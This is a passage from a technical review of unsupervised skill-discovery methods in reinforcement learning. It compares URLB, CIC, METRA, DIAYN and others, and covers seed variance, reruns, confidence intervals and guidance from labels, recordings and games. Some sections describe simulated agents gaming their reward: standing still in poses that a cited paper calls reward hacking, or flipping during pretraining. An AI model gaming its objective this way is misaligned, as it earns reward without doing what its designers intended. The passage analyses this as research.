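$$z_{\text{new}} = \frac{\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0)}{\lVert \phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0)\rVert}.$$

Since GenDa makes both changes, its lead over METRA in the table doesn't show the effect of hiding the position alone. Park and colleagues tested the two changes separately on Quadruped. Without the second encoding, the agent still covered a wide area during pretraining but struggled with random starts, which is strong evidence that wide coverage and reusable skills are different achievements. Without relabelling, the agent failed to learn useful skills efficiently.

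Increasing pretraining on the humanoid from 2 million to 10 million steps raised GenDa's success rate in a difficult maze from 0.14 to 0.41. With random starts on open ground, the rate fell from 0.77 to 0.68, a change well within the variation between seeds.

Park and colleagues also changed the background colours in Quadruped's images. GenDa kept 81% of its floor coverage with plain backgrounds it hadn't seen before, and 62% with colour gradients. Without the second encoding, it kept 41% and 23%. Hiding irrelevant information therefore helped with changes in appearance as well as position, though GenDa still lost a good deal of coverage.

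These tests compare skill-learning methods only with each other. ICM, RND and APT learn a single policy with no skill vector, so a controller has no skills to choose from. Researchers could give a curious agent a set of saved policies, as Groth and colleagues did for the arm with cubes, and test those from new starting positions. Until someone does, we can't tell whether sensitivity to starting position is specific to skill learning or affects any policy that receives its absolute position as input and always starts in the same place.

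## How consistent results are across seeds and reruns

A method is hard to rely on if retraining with a different seed produces an agent that scores or behaves very differently. Consistent scores don't guarantee consistent behaviour. For example, two DIAYN agents could both score 700 on Quadruped's stand task even if one had learned sixteen ways of crouching and the other a mixture of crouches and rolls.

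Two agents that learn the same skills could also score differently, because each has only 4,000 steps to choose a skill and could pick a poor one by chance. In an early version of *CIC*, submitted to ICLR, Laskin and colleagues found that CIC's best skill did eight times as well as its worst on Quadruped's stand task before fine-tuning.

### From standard errors to the spread of single runs

The published tables give a mean and a standard error for each task. The standard error describes how uncertain the mean is. To find out how much single runs differ, we need the standard deviation $s$, which we can recover from the number of runs $n$:

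$$\text{standard error} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad s = \text{standard error} \times \sqrt{n}.$$

On Quadruped's walk task, Laskin and colleagues report a return of 436 ± 79 for APS over ten seeds. The 79 is a standard error, so the standard deviation across seeds is about $79 \times \sqrt{10} \approx 250$, and the range within one standard deviation of the mean is 186 to 686. A single training run could easily produce either a poor walker or a decent one.

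The mean is also uncertain. With ten runs, its 95% confidence interval extends about 2.26 standard errors on each side, from 257 to 615. The standard deviation is only a rough estimate too. If the scores were normally distributed, its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 170 to 460.

The table uses the same calculation to compare how much the families vary between seeds. It gives each method's standard deviation in *CIC*, averaged over the four tasks for each body.

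| Method | Family | Walker | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | Knowledge | 81 | 117 |
| Disagreement | Knowledge | 78 | 172 |
| RND | Knowledge | 82 | 79 |
| APT | Data | 92 | 81 |
| ProtoRL | Data | 74 | 148 |
| SMM | Competence | 84 | 24 |
| DIAYN | Competence | 77 | 155 |
| APS | Competence | 126 | 158 |
| CIC | Competence | 70 | 147 |

The skill-learning methods as a group don't stand out in how much their results vary between runs. APS varied the most on Walker, but Disagreement varied more than any skill-learning method on Quadruped. SMM looks very consistent on Quadruped only because it did badly in nearly every run, with an average return of 99.

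With spreads this large, an experiment with ten seeds per method can reliably detect only large differences. If two methods each have a standard deviation of 150, their true means must differ by nearly 190 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. Detecting a difference of 100 points equally reliably would take about 35 seeds per method. Many gaps between neighbouring methods on single tasks are smaller than 100 points.

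### What the ten seeds repeat

A run has two stages, pretraining and fine-tuning, and either could go unusually well or badly. In *URLB*, Laskin and colleagues evaluate each task over ten seeds but don't specify whether each seed had its own pretraining run. The ten fine-tuning runs could all have started from the same pretrained agent.

This would make a big difference to the errors. Let $\sigma_p$ be the standard deviation due to pretraining and $\sigma_f$ the standard deviation due to fine-tuning. The variance of the mean score is then

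$$\frac{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_f^2}{10} \;\;\text{with ten pretrained agents,} \qquad \sigma_p^2 + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{10} \;\;\text{with one.}$$

If all ten scores came from one pretrained agent, they would differ only because of fine-tuning. The published standard error would then estimate $\sigma_f/\sqrt{10}$ and leave out $\sigma_p$, the variation from pretraining. If $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_f$ were equal, the true standard error would be $\sqrt{11}$, or about 3.3, times the published one.

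Even with ten pretrained agents, a body's four tasks are not independent, because they all start from the same pretrained weights. A pretraining run that ends with the quadruped stuck on its back could lower all four of the quadruped's scores.

### The same eight methods, run again

*CIC* provides an unusual check on URLB's results. Laskin and colleagues reran the eight original methods with 2 million steps of pretraining and ten seeds per task, and they report using URLB's code and hyperparameters. If only the seeds had changed, most new means should be within about two combined standard errors of the old ones.

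The table compares the two papers' Quadruped results for four of the methods. Each cell gives the return in *URLB*, then the return in *CIC*, followed in brackets by the difference between them, measured in combined standard errors.

| Task | ICM | Disagreement | RND | APT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 329 → 312 (0.2) | 840 → 512 (3.5) | 804 → 766 (0.6) | 622 → 872 (4.1) |
| Walk | 143 → 126 (0.4) | 721 → 293 (6.4) | 826 → 536 (6.7) | 434 → 770 (4.2) |
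| Run | 133 → 110 (0.9) | 461 → 337 (3.8) | 462 → 459 (0.1) | 339 → 492 (3.6) |
| Jump | 205 → 178 (0.6) | 668 → 389 (4.2) | 590 → 637 (1.3) | 462 → 648 (3.6) |

Nine of the 16 gaps are more than twice their combined standard error, but we would expect only about one that large from seed variation alone. On all four tasks, scores fell for Disagreement and rose for APT. ICM did badly both times, and its scores barely changed.

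The ranking on Quadruped changed almost completely. Disagreement went from first of the eight methods to sixth, and APT from fifth to first. APS had the highest return on the run task in URLB, 465 ± 37, but scored 281 ± 17 in the rerun and came sixth.

The Jaco results were much more consistent. Five of the 16 gaps for the same four methods still exceed two combined standard errors, one of them barely, but most of the gaps are small in absolute terms. SMM, DIAYN and APS were the three worst methods on the arm in both papers, so their poor performance there is one of the more reliable findings from these experiments.

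The comparison between families partly survived too. To put the bodies on one scale, we can divide each method's average return on a body by the average reference return for that body, and then average over the three bodies:

| Family | URLB paper | CIC paper |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-based | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Data-based | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Competence-based, without CIC | 0.47 | 0.42 |

Skill learning came last in both papers, while curiosity and state coverage ranked in the opposite order. These results support the claim that the older skill-learning methods did worst on average, but they don't show which of the other two families is better.

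CIC's lead also depends a lot on which baseline scores we use. With this way of averaging, CIC scores 0.77, which is 66% above APS and 16% above the best competing method in the rerun. Against URLB's original scores, it would be 35% above APS and 8% above the best competitor, which would then be Disagreement. The original scores may not be a fair comparison, though, if the code had changed by the time researchers ran CIC.

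### Why the two papers disagree

Yang and colleagues ran seven of the same methods for their BeCL paper, and this third set of results helps narrow down the cause. The table gives average returns over each body's four tasks.

| Method | Walker: URLB | Walker: CIC | Walker: BeCL | Quadruped: URLB | Quadruped: CIC | Quadruped: BeCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | 632 | 538 | 547 | 203 | 182 | 186 |
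| Disagreement | 656 | 462 | 485 | 673 | 383 | 458 |
| RND | 676 | 624 | 648 | 671 | 600 | 605 |
| APT | 624 | 663 | 674 | 464 | 696 | 471 |
| SMM | 658 | 643 | 643 | 267 | 99 | 182 |
| DIAYN | 536 | 418 | 446 | 526 | 630 | 517 |
| APS | 566 | 462 | 468 | 580 | 431 | 353 |

On Walker, results in the CIC and BeCL papers differ by an average of 15 points per method, while those in the CIC and URLB papers differ by 88. If seeds caused these gaps, the CIC and BeCL results should differ from each other about as much as each differs from URLB's. The most likely explanation is a systematic change after the URLB experiments, such as in the code, settings or simulator.

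The Quadruped results don't follow this pattern. The average difference is 83 points between the CIC and BeCL papers and 89 between the BeCL and URLB papers. APT scores 464 in the URLB paper and 471 in the BeCL paper, but 696 in the CIC paper. URLB's public code has two versions of APT, so the papers may have tested different ones under the same name.

Pretraining luck may also have contributed to the differences on Quadruped. If both papers had fine-tuned all ten seeds from one pretrained agent, and both stages varied equally, Disagreement's gap of 6.4 on the walk task would shrink to about 1.9. Pretraining luck would also explain why Disagreement's scores fell on all four tasks together. But it would be strange for it to cause large gaps on Walker between the URLB and CIC papers and almost none between the CIC and BeCL papers.

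Rerunning the baseline agent, which has no pretraining, would have helped to separate these explanations. If its scores had also changed, the cause would probably be the simulator or the fine-tuning code; otherwise, pretraining would be the most likely cause. But *CIC* almost certainly copied the baseline's scores from the URLB paper, since the means and standard errors are identical on all twelve tasks. The 1,080 runs counted in *CIC* also cover only CIC and the eight other pretrained methods.

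Laskin and colleagues warn in *URLB* that small differences in implementation can cause large differences in performance, even when two methods use the same learning algorithm. URLB's shared codebase makes comparisons within one paper fairer, but the reruns suggest that scores from different papers still aren't interchangeable.

### Why CIC's reported gains changed

CIC's headline gains also differ between versions of the paper. In the ICLR submission, Laskin and colleagues report a 91% improvement over the next best skill-learning method and 26% over the next best method of any kind. The later version reports 79% and 18%. The method changed between the two versions, and only CIC's scores changed with it. The difference is not good evidence of variation between seeds, because all the scores for the eight competing methods are identical in both versions.

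The earlier method rewarded the agent for both varied transitions and recognisable skills:

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{entropy}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{discriminator}}.$$

A grid sweep selected $\alpha = 0.9$ for Walker and Quadruped. The two reward terms have different scales, so this value gave them roughly equal influence. On Jaco, $\alpha$ was 0, so the agent received only the discriminator reward. The later method uses only the entropy reward on all three bodies.

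CIC's average return on Jaco fell from 162 to 150, while its averages on the other two bodies barely changed. The normalised mean over all twelve tasks therefore fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. The IQM fell further, from about 0.82 (judging from the reported gains) to 0.77.

In the earlier Jaco result, the agent did well on the arm when its reward depended entirely on the skill. Laskin and colleagues suggest that entropy matters less for an arm fixed to a table, because it can't fall over, and that skills that move the hand to a definite place are more useful there than periodic motion. The result is further evidence that rewarding recognisable skills doesn't always fail on Jaco, even though DIAYN does.

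The earlier version's larger gain is less impressive because that version used a setting chosen separately for each body. The later, smaller gain is probably a better guide to how CIC would perform on a new body.

### Sensitivity to settings

Settings matter for skill learning more generally. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (Chalumeau et al., 2022) compared four skill-learning methods based on reinforcement learning with four from Quality Diversity, a branch of evolutionary computation. A Quality Diversity algorithm keeps a collection of policies that behave differently, makes altered copies of them, and adds a copy if it behaves in a new way or performs better than a similar policy already in the collection.

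Chalumeau and colleagues measured how diverse the skills were, how well they adapted to changed conditions, and how useful they were to a controller that combined them. The evolutionary methods matched or sometimes beat the reinforcement-learning methods, and were less sensitive to their settings. No single method came close to the best possible performance in all environments.

Sensitivity to settings is easy to confuse with sensitivity to seeds. If a method works only within a narrow range of settings, a small change to the code or the agent's body may push it outside that range, and the result could look like an unlucky seed. Running more seeds would not help, because every run would use the same unsuitable settings.

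A drawback of Quality Diversity is that a person usually has to choose the features that define different behaviour, such as how long each foot touches the ground. DIAYN doesn't strictly need this choice, but on Ant it learned to travel only after researchers restricted its discriminator to the body's position. Comparisons between the two therefore depend partly on how much human help each gets.

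### What confidence intervals do and don't cover

Concern about using too few seeds predates these benchmarks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson and colleagues (2018) ran one algorithm ten times on half-cheetah, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed so much that a reader could have taken them for different algorithms.

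Agarwal and colleagues, who recommended the IQM, also recommended reporting intervals instead of single numbers, and *CIC* follows this advice with stratified bootstrap intervals. On URLB, the method works as follows:

1. For each task, draw ten scores at random from the ten that were observed, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate the IQM of all 120 drawn scores.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

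"Stratified" means each task contributes ten scores to every draw, so an easy task can't appear more often than a hard one by chance. The interval shows how much the IQM might have changed with different runs on the same tasks, and it doesn't require scores to follow a normal distribution.

These intervals measure uncertainty and can't remove bias, although Laskin and colleagues present them as a way to keep their statistics unbiased. If researchers choose settings by their performance on the test tasks, every score may be too high, and resampling those scores gives an interval around a number that is too high. The interval also doesn't account for changes in the code, because it describes only runs of the code that produced the scores.

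The standard procedure also draws each task's scores separately, as if the 120 runs were independent. On URLB, tasks with the same body may share pretrained agents. Suppose the four Quadruped tasks use the same ten agents, and the scores from one agent have a correlation of $\rho$ between tasks. The variance of the average over the four tasks is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{40}\,(1 + 3\rho),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation on each task. With $\rho = 0.5$, the true standard error is $\sqrt{2.5}$, or about 1.6, times what the calculation gives under independence. Researchers could fix this by drawing whole pretrained agents, together with all their task scores, instead of drawing single runs.

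Rare failures are also easy to miss. If a method fails in one run out of ten on average, an experiment with ten seeds has a 35% chance of containing no failures ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). The bootstrap can only reuse observed scores, so the interval would then not reflect the risk. Even when failures occur, the IQM can exclude them. Someone who needs a single working robot would learn more from a plot of all the runs.

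### Whether different seeds learn the same skills

Eysenbach and colleagues claimed in the DIAYN paper that changing the seed had no noticeable effect on the skills learned and little effect on later tasks. They also argued that DIAYN should train stably because its policy and discriminator cooperate. They used plots to show that the skills were consistent, but didn't measure how much the skills differed between seeds. The plots come from simpler environments and the Gym bodies, not from URLB.

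Training can be stable even when the skills are inconsistent across seeds. Swapping the behaviours of skills 3 and 7 doesn't change DIAYN's reward, as long as the discriminator swaps its labels too. With 16 skills there are $16!$ (about 21 trillion) equally good ways to assign the labels, so comparing skill 3 from one seed with skill 3 from another is meaningless.

The learned behaviours can also differ between runs. In the grid of 100 cells with four skills, mutual information is the same whether the skills divide the grid into four square blocks or four vertical strips. Both are optimal, and the seed may well determine which one the agent learns. A simulated body can move in far more distinguishable ways, so there is little reason to expect two runs to produce the same skills.

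A fair comparison has to match the skills first. If $\rho^A_k$ is the distribution of states that skill $k$ visits under seed A, and $D$ measures the distance between two distributions, we could define the difference between the two sets of $K$ skills as

$$d(A,B) = \min_{m}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} D\big(\rho^A_k,\; \rho^B_{m(k)}\big),$$

where $m$ pairs each skill from A with a different skill from B. A standard matching algorithm finds the best pairing quickly, without checking all 21 trillion.

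For example, suppose seed A's four skills walk north, east, south and west, and seed B's walk east, south, west and north. The best pairing matches the skills by direction and reduces the difference to zero. If seed B's skills walk northeast, southeast, southwest and northwest instead, some difference remains under any pairing, although both agents cover the floor equally well and use the same gait. Whether this should count as different behaviour depends on what the skills are for. It would matter if a controller needed to go due north, but it might not matter to a researcher studying gaits.

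Neither *URLB* nor *CIC* reports a comparison like this. Groth and colleagues' detailed timelines of curious agents each describe one seed, so they don't provide one either. The ICLR version of *CIC* does include one measure of behaviour that doesn't depend on labels, an estimate of how varied the agents' transitions were during pretraining on Quadruped. DIAYN's transitions were much less varied than CIC's. This is consistent with Laskin and colleagues' visual impression that DIAYN's skills are mostly static, but two agents could have equally varied transitions and still learn different skills.

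A more recent theoretical result concerns what different runs should have in common. In *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Reizinger and colleagues (2025) prove that CSF, the simpler relative of METRA, can recover the environment's true features up to a linear transformation, so each learned feature is a weighted sum of the true ones. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if ideal data would determine it, apart from stated ambiguities such as this one.

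The proof requires that the method use an inner product, $\phi(s)^\top z$, to score how well states and skills match, and that the skills be diverse enough to distinguish the features. If an agent never does anything that separates two features, they can't be identified individually from its data.

If two seeds both reach this ideal solution, and the transformations can be inverted, their learned features must be linear transformations of each other:

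$$\phi_B(s) = M\,\phi_A(s).$$

Researchers could test this by fitting $M$ on some states and checking how well it predicts the features of other states. A poor fit would mean that at least one run had not reached the solution the theorem describes.

A perfect fit wouldn't guarantee the same skills. For the two agents to give every state the same score, skill $z_B$ in the second must correspond to $z_A = M^\top z_B$ in the first. If $M$ is a rotation, every unit-length skill vector has a unit-length counterpart, and the two sets of skills can match after relabelling. If $M$ stretches some directions more than others, some counterparts don't have length 1, so the first agent never trained on them. The first agent's policy may also have learned a different gait for the same direction.

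The theorem therefore gives some reason to expect consistent features from CSF under ideal conditions, but much less reason to expect consistent behaviour. It also doesn't cover DIAYN as URLB runs it, because DIAYN's discriminator is an ordinary classifier over 16 separate skills. The most direct test of DIAYN's consistency would be to pretrain ten agents on each URLB body, match their skills, and compare the remaining differences between seeds with the differences between skills within one seed.

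## What these benchmarks cannot show about richer environments

Even a ranking that held for every seed would apply only to three simulated bodies, each alone in a nearly empty environment. Laskin and colleagues concede in *URLB* that its tasks are "far from the visual and combinatorial complexity of real-world robotics". In 2021 they could reasonably argue that agents should get better at these tasks before moving on to harder ones. That argument is weaker now that agents with a world model nearly solve the pixel version of the benchmark.

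### What the twelve tasks leave out

A robot in a home or factory would face several conditions that URLB doesn't include:

- Many objects. None of the twelve tasks requires the agent to move an object. Five objects that can each be in ten places have 100,000 possible arrangements, and 16 skills could produce only a small share of them.
- Other agents. A person or an opponent affects what happens next and may respond to what the robot does, so a behaviour that worked before can stop working.
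- Irreversible effects. Every episode starts afresh, so an agent can't ruin anything for longer than one episode.
- Long horizons. No task requires a long series of unrewarded steps, such as fetching a key for a door that the agent will reach much later. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its value.
- Behaviour that the tasks don't reward. The score is the task return, so it leaves out everything else the agent does.

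These omissions probably don't affect the three families equally. Suppose the environment contains a vase that stays broken once it breaks. A curious agent would be rewarded for breaking it because the result would produce some prediction error, and a state-coverage agent would be rewarded for reaching a new region of states. A DIAYN agent would be rewarded only if the broken vase helped to identify its skill. Loose objects could also favour curiosity by giving the agent more to learn about, as the cubes seem to have done in Groth and colleagues' experiment. We can't estimate the size of any of these effects from URLB's scores.

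### How a harmful habit can leave the score unchanged

Suppose we split each state into two parts, $s_t = (x_t, y_t)$, and the task reward depends only on $x_t$. The expected return is then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(x_t)\Big].$$

Two agents that produce the same $x_t$ get the same score, even if their $y_t$ differs. If a walking task rewards only speed and an upright torso, an agent that slams its feet into the floor can score as well as one that steps lightly. Fine-tuning does not penalize the slamming unless it slows the agent down or tips it over. The score can also miss useful skills, such as recovering from a push, if nothing in the task pushes the agent.

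URLB scores would still reflect some bad habits. An agent that keeps rolling across the floor should do badly on a task that requires an upright torso. But rolling during pretraining doesn't lower the score if the agent stops once it receives the task reward. Two million pretraining steps are 2,000 episodes on Walker or Quadruped. If an agent flipped over in 70% of them, roughly METRA's rate on Cheetah, it would flip in 1,400 episodes before being scored. These flips are harmless in simulation but might destroy a real robot.

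For skill-learning methods, the score also doesn't measure most of what the agent learned. URLB's DIAYN has 16 skills, and fine-tuning starts from one of them. The other 15 could be useless or dangerous without affecting the score. This matters a lot if a controller will need to choose among the skills, though little if the goal is just one walking robot.

Laskin and colleagues warn that agents trained without task rewards "may develop policies that are not aligned with human intent". They worry that more capable robots could accidentally damage themselves or their surroundings, and suggest keeping exploration within limits that people accept. URLB doesn't measure harm, so this warning is a prediction rather than a finding from the benchmark.

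Yang and colleagues measured one kind of undesirable behaviour when testing FoG, which multiplies METRA's reward by a score for desirable states. They marked part of the floor as hazardous and subtracted the agent's coverage of that part from its coverage of the rest. METRA scored poorly because it went everywhere, and LSD because it hardly moved. An agent that covers ten safe squares and ten hazardous ones scores zero on this measure, as does an agent that stays put, so reporting the two kinds of coverage separately would be more informative.

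### Curiosity and exploration bonuses in video games

Video games include some of the conditions that URLB leaves out. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two simulated-robot tasks and two mazes. One maze had a television that the agent could control, a version of the noisy TV problem.

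Burda and colleagues trained agents without game reward, but the agents could still learn behaviour that earned it. URLB's test differs because it includes fine-tuning. Burda and colleagues also compared ways of representing the images for the prediction network. Predicting raw pixels worked badly in all the environments, and encoding the pixels into features first worked better. A comparison of curiosity with other objectives could therefore depend heavily on the features used.

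These results show that curiosity can produce useful behaviour in a much wider range of environments than URLB's. They don't show that it is the best way to earn game reward. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested a more practical use, in which the agent receives the game's reward plus an exploration bonus:

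$$r_t = r_t^{\text{game}} + \beta\, r_t^{\text{bonus}}.$$

The weight $\beta$ sets how much the bonus counts. Like URLB's designers, the researchers used the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, for every method and changed only the bonus. Rainbow learns the value of each joystick action. They tested the agents on seven Atari games that earlier work had identified as hard to explore, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, and on games where exploration isn't a problem.

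The newer bonuses gave no significant improvement on *Montezuma's Revenge* or the other hard games. On easier games, bonuses could lower the score, sometimes below that of $\epsilon$-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability $\epsilon$. Similarly, URLB found that with state inputs, an agent without pretraining was competitive with most pretrained ones. In both cases, the methods looked less impressive once they shared a learning algorithm.

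The two game studies are compatible. An agent may find game rewards through curiosity alone, but benefit little from added curiosity when it already receives those rewards. Taïga and colleagues trained their agents with the task reward from the start, so their results don't show whether reward-free pretraining would have helped.

Neither study compares skill learning with both curiosity and state coverage, so neither can show whether URLB's ranking of the three families holds in games. The DISDAIN experiments trained skill-learning agents on Atari, but their main measure was how many skills an agent learned. In the recordings from Atari and Minecraft, empowerment correlated less strongly with task reward than the other objectives did, but nobody trained those agents on empowerment. The good results for curiosity in games and the weak results for bonuses therefore neither extend URLB's ranking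 to games nor overturn it.

### Recorded motions for a simulated human body

Complex bodies pose a different problem, because an agent can move them in many novel or recognisable ways that aren't useful. In *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025) used METRA to train a simulated human body with 359-dimensional observations and 69-dimensional actions. METRA had produced large, purposeful-looking movements on simpler bodies, but here the arms, legs, torso and head moved independently, and the skills looked like random jittering.

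Their own method, RGSD, starts from 20 recorded motions of walking, running, sidestepping, moving backward and punching. It works as follows:

1. Train an encoder $\mu$ that turns each state into a vector of length 1. States from the same recording should get similar vectors, and states from different recordings should get different ones. This step needs no interaction with the environment.
2. Give the policy a skill vector $z$. Sometimes $z$ is the average vector of a recording, and sometimes it is a random direction.
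3. Reward the policy for reaching states whose vectors point in the same direction as $z$.

The reward is

$$r(s,z) = C + \kappa\,\mu(s)^\top z,$$

where $C$ and $\kappa$ are constants. This is DIAYN's reward, with the encoder in the role of the discriminator. DIAYN's own discriminator learns from whatever the agent happens to do, whereas this encoder has already learned to recognise the recorded motions. If $z$ is the vector for running, the agent earns most by visiting states that resemble running.

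When $z$ is a random direction, the agent is meant to find new behaviours related to the recorded ones. A copy of the encoder keeps learning during this part of training, with a penalty for moving away from the original. RGSD reproduced the recorded motions and also learned variations on them.

Besides the recordings, the agent gets help from how episodes start and end. They start from recorded states and end when the body falls or, during imitation, when the agent strays too far from the recording. The experiment still shows clearly that the same reward formula can lead to very different behaviour, depending on how the discriminator learned.

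### Labels and pictures as guidance

Recorded motions are expensive, so other researchers have people label the agent's behaviour as it trains. The labels give a rare estimate of how much of an agent's unguided behaviour is useful. In Hussonnois and colleagues' experiments, a simulated labeller either named a behaviour or marked it irrelevant. When the method picked behaviours at random for labelling, more than half of the labels were "irrelevant". Only 15% of the samples on Quadruped and 2% on Hopper received a relevant label.

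These percentages depend on what counts as relevant. The labels were based only on the rewards for each body's four test tasks, so a behaviour useful only for some fifth task would have counted as irrelevant. The labels also gave the agent information about its test tasks that CIC and the other unguided methods didn't receive, so Hussonnois and colleagues were comparing agents with different amounts of help.

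Using the labels collected so far to predict which new samples would be relevant reduced the number of labels wasted on irrelevant behaviour. More than half of the labels then went to relevant behaviour on every body, and 79% did on Walker. With only 40 labels instead of 1,400, the agent still beat ComSD, an unguided successor to CIC, when tested without fine-tuning.

Feedback from real people may be less consistent than simulated labels. In a two-dimensional navigation task, the researchers themselves labelled 400 samples in about 20 minutes. The agent learned skills similar to those it had learned from simulated labels, even though the two sets of labels disagreed 30% of the time. This is encouraging, but sorting paths on a flat map is much easier than deciding whether a four-legged robot is jumping or stumbling.

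Labels can also spread to nearby states. Luan and colleagues have a labeller mark short pieces of behaviour as bad, neutral or good, and build on METRA's encoding $\phi$. If $d_0$, $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the distances in $\phi$ from a state to the nearest bad, neutral and good examples, its weight is

$$w(s) = \frac{e^{-d_1} + 2e^{-d_2}}{e^{-d_0} + e^{-d_1} + e^{-d_2}}.$$

A state at distances of 3, 2 and 0.5 gets a weight of about 1.7, close to the maximum of 2. The agent's reward is METRA's reward multiplied by this weight, so the agent gets more reward for moving in good regions.

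The method assumes that consecutive states are usually about equally desirable. This assumption is reasonable when a robot walks into a forbidden area, but less so when it falls over. Standing and fallen states are close together in METRA's $\phi$, so a fallen robot could get a high weight from a nearby "good" example. Labeling many fallen states would help, but the method would then need more feedback in the cases where safety matters.

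Guidance can also fail in ways similar to unguided rewards. One of FoG's baselines, DoDont, learns from demonstrations of good and bad behaviour. On Cheetah, DoDont's classifier used the colour of the ground to tell normal postures from flips, and the agent flipped in more than 35% of episodes. A hand-written score, the reward for running minus the reward for flipping, produced mostly static behaviour. But when the aim was to avoid part of the floor, a hand-written score worked better than FoG's, because the rule was easy to state.

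Yang and colleagues also trained an agent on the desirability score alone, without METRA's reward, and it hardly moved. An agent can score well for standing normally by standing still, so guidance that only rules out bad states may not produce any skills. In FoG, METRA's reward led the agent to move, and the score influenced which kinds of movement it learned.

### Does mutual information only sort behaviours?

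Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, make a general claim about all these methods. They argue that mutual information mainly decides which behaviour belongs to which skill, while some other signal decides which behaviours emerge. Their own method, GGSD, gets that signal from competitive games:

- In AntSumo, two four-legged bodies try to push each other out of an arena.
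- In AntFencing, they try to touch the opponent's torso with a front leg.
- In FrankaAirHockey, two robot arms try to score goals with a puck.
- In G1Boxing, two humanoid robots try to hit each other's head or torso.

The agent has a high-level policy that picks one of five or six skills every ten steps, and a low-level policy that carries out the skill. It plays against saved copies of itself. The high-level policy receives only the game reward, while the low-level policy receives

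$$r = r_{\text{game}} + \lambda \log q(z \mid s).$$

The discriminator $q$ and the low-level policy receive information only about the agent's own body. This stops the agent from using the opponent's position to make its skills recognisable, and should make each skill more predictable for a person who uses it later.

Once the discriminator recognises a skill with certainty, $\log q$ is 0, and only the game reward can still change the agent's behaviour. This fits the claim, but the mutual-information term isn't small. In AntSumo, $\lambda$ is 0.02, and a full match lasts 600 steps. With five skills, the agent earns $600 \times 0.02 \times \log 5$, or about 19 points before discounting, more per full match when the discriminator is always right than when it guesses at random, compared with 20 points for winning.

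Rho and colleagues compared GGSD's skills with those of DIAYN, METRA and DADS, another mutual-information method. A vision-language model described a five-second video of each skill in one sentence. They then turned the sentences into vectors $e_i$ and averaged the differences between all pairs of the $K$ skills:

$$D = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\big).$$

If the model found no meaning in a skill, every pair that included that skill scored 0. Five skills make ten pairs, so if two skills are meaningless, seven of the ten pairs score 0.

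Over three seeds, GGSD scored about twice as high as the best competing method on the four-legged body and the humanoid, and 28% higher on the arm. The score, $D$, depends on how much the descriptions of the skills differ, which floor coverage doesn't measure. If METRA learns to crawl in five directions, the five descriptions may be nearly identical, making $D$ low even though the agent covers the whole floor.

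The comparison doesn't settle how useful the skills are, though. It used only five skills from METRA's continuous skill space. For the arm, the model was used to identify which region of the table the arm moved over, so an arm that stops in five different places can get a high score. GGSD's arm skills behave this way, each moving the hand to part of the table and keeping it there.

These static skills were useful in combination. The agent moved its arm quickly enough to hit the puck by switching between them, and the humanoid produced a strong punch when it switched from a backward lean to another skill. A frozen pose can therefore be useful as a target if something else chooses when to move to the next one. URLB doesn't allow this because fine-tuning keeps one skill.

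The best evidence that the skills are useful comes from a test with people. Five participants, including two of the authors, chose GGSD's skills in real time to steer the four-legged body and the humanoid through mazes, and to make the four-legged body push a cube, without further training of the policies. They succeeded at least 84% of the time on average in each task, even though the training games had no mazes or cubes and the test used a different simulator. The participants didn't try DIAYN's or METRA's skills, so we can't tell how much of this success came from the game.

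The experiments support one half of the claim fairly well, that mutual information alone often gives an agent no reason to prefer useful behaviour. RGSD's results point the same way. To test the other half, researchers could train agents on the game reward without the mutual-information term and check whether the same behaviours still emerge but are less neatly sorted into skills.

METRA is hard to reconcile with the claim that mutual information needs another signal, because it learned to travel in every direction on Ant without recordings, labels or games. Temporal distance could be counted as METRA's other signal. That seems fair, but then any preference built into an objective would count as guidance, and the claim would be hard to disprove. It would be more useful to claim that mutual information needs an additional source of structure, which need not come from people or tasks. Temporal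 distance was enough on Ant but not on the body with 69 action dimensions.

The claim also underestimates how much the discriminator's inputs matter. In the Ant environment, DIAYN learned to travel when its discriminator received only the body's position. Mutual information did influence which behaviours emerged there, because only some behaviours could earn reward.

Games also have limits as a source of guidance. Rho and colleagues acknowledge that an agent learns only what its game requires, so boxing is unlikely to teach it to handle small objects. The rewards they use also include more than the rules of a game. The boxing reward increases when the humanoid faces and approaches its opponent, and decreases when its actions change suddenly. In AntSumo, an agent loses if it falls, so it has a reason to balance even before it learns to win.

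### A quadruped robot with three discriminators

In *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested different discriminator inputs on a realistic simulated robot, the Unitree A1, which has four legs and 12 joints. They trained it on 100 skills. Three agents each used a single discriminator, as in DIAYN, and differed in the inputs it received. A fourth used three discriminators, each of which received its own part of the observation.

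| Discriminator input | State coverage |
|---|---|
| Linear and angular velocity | 42.9% |
| Velocities and body tilt | 49.6% |
| Velocities, tilt, joint positions and joint speeds | 22.2% |
| Three discriminators: velocities; tilt; joints | 58.7% |

Reward rose fastest and coverage was lowest when a single discriminator received all the inputs. In most of the skills learned this way, the agent stood still in different poses. Cui and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning the agent earned more reward without learning what the researchers wanted.

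Their solution averages the reward over the three discriminators:

$$r = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} \log q_i(z \mid o_i) - \log p(z),$$

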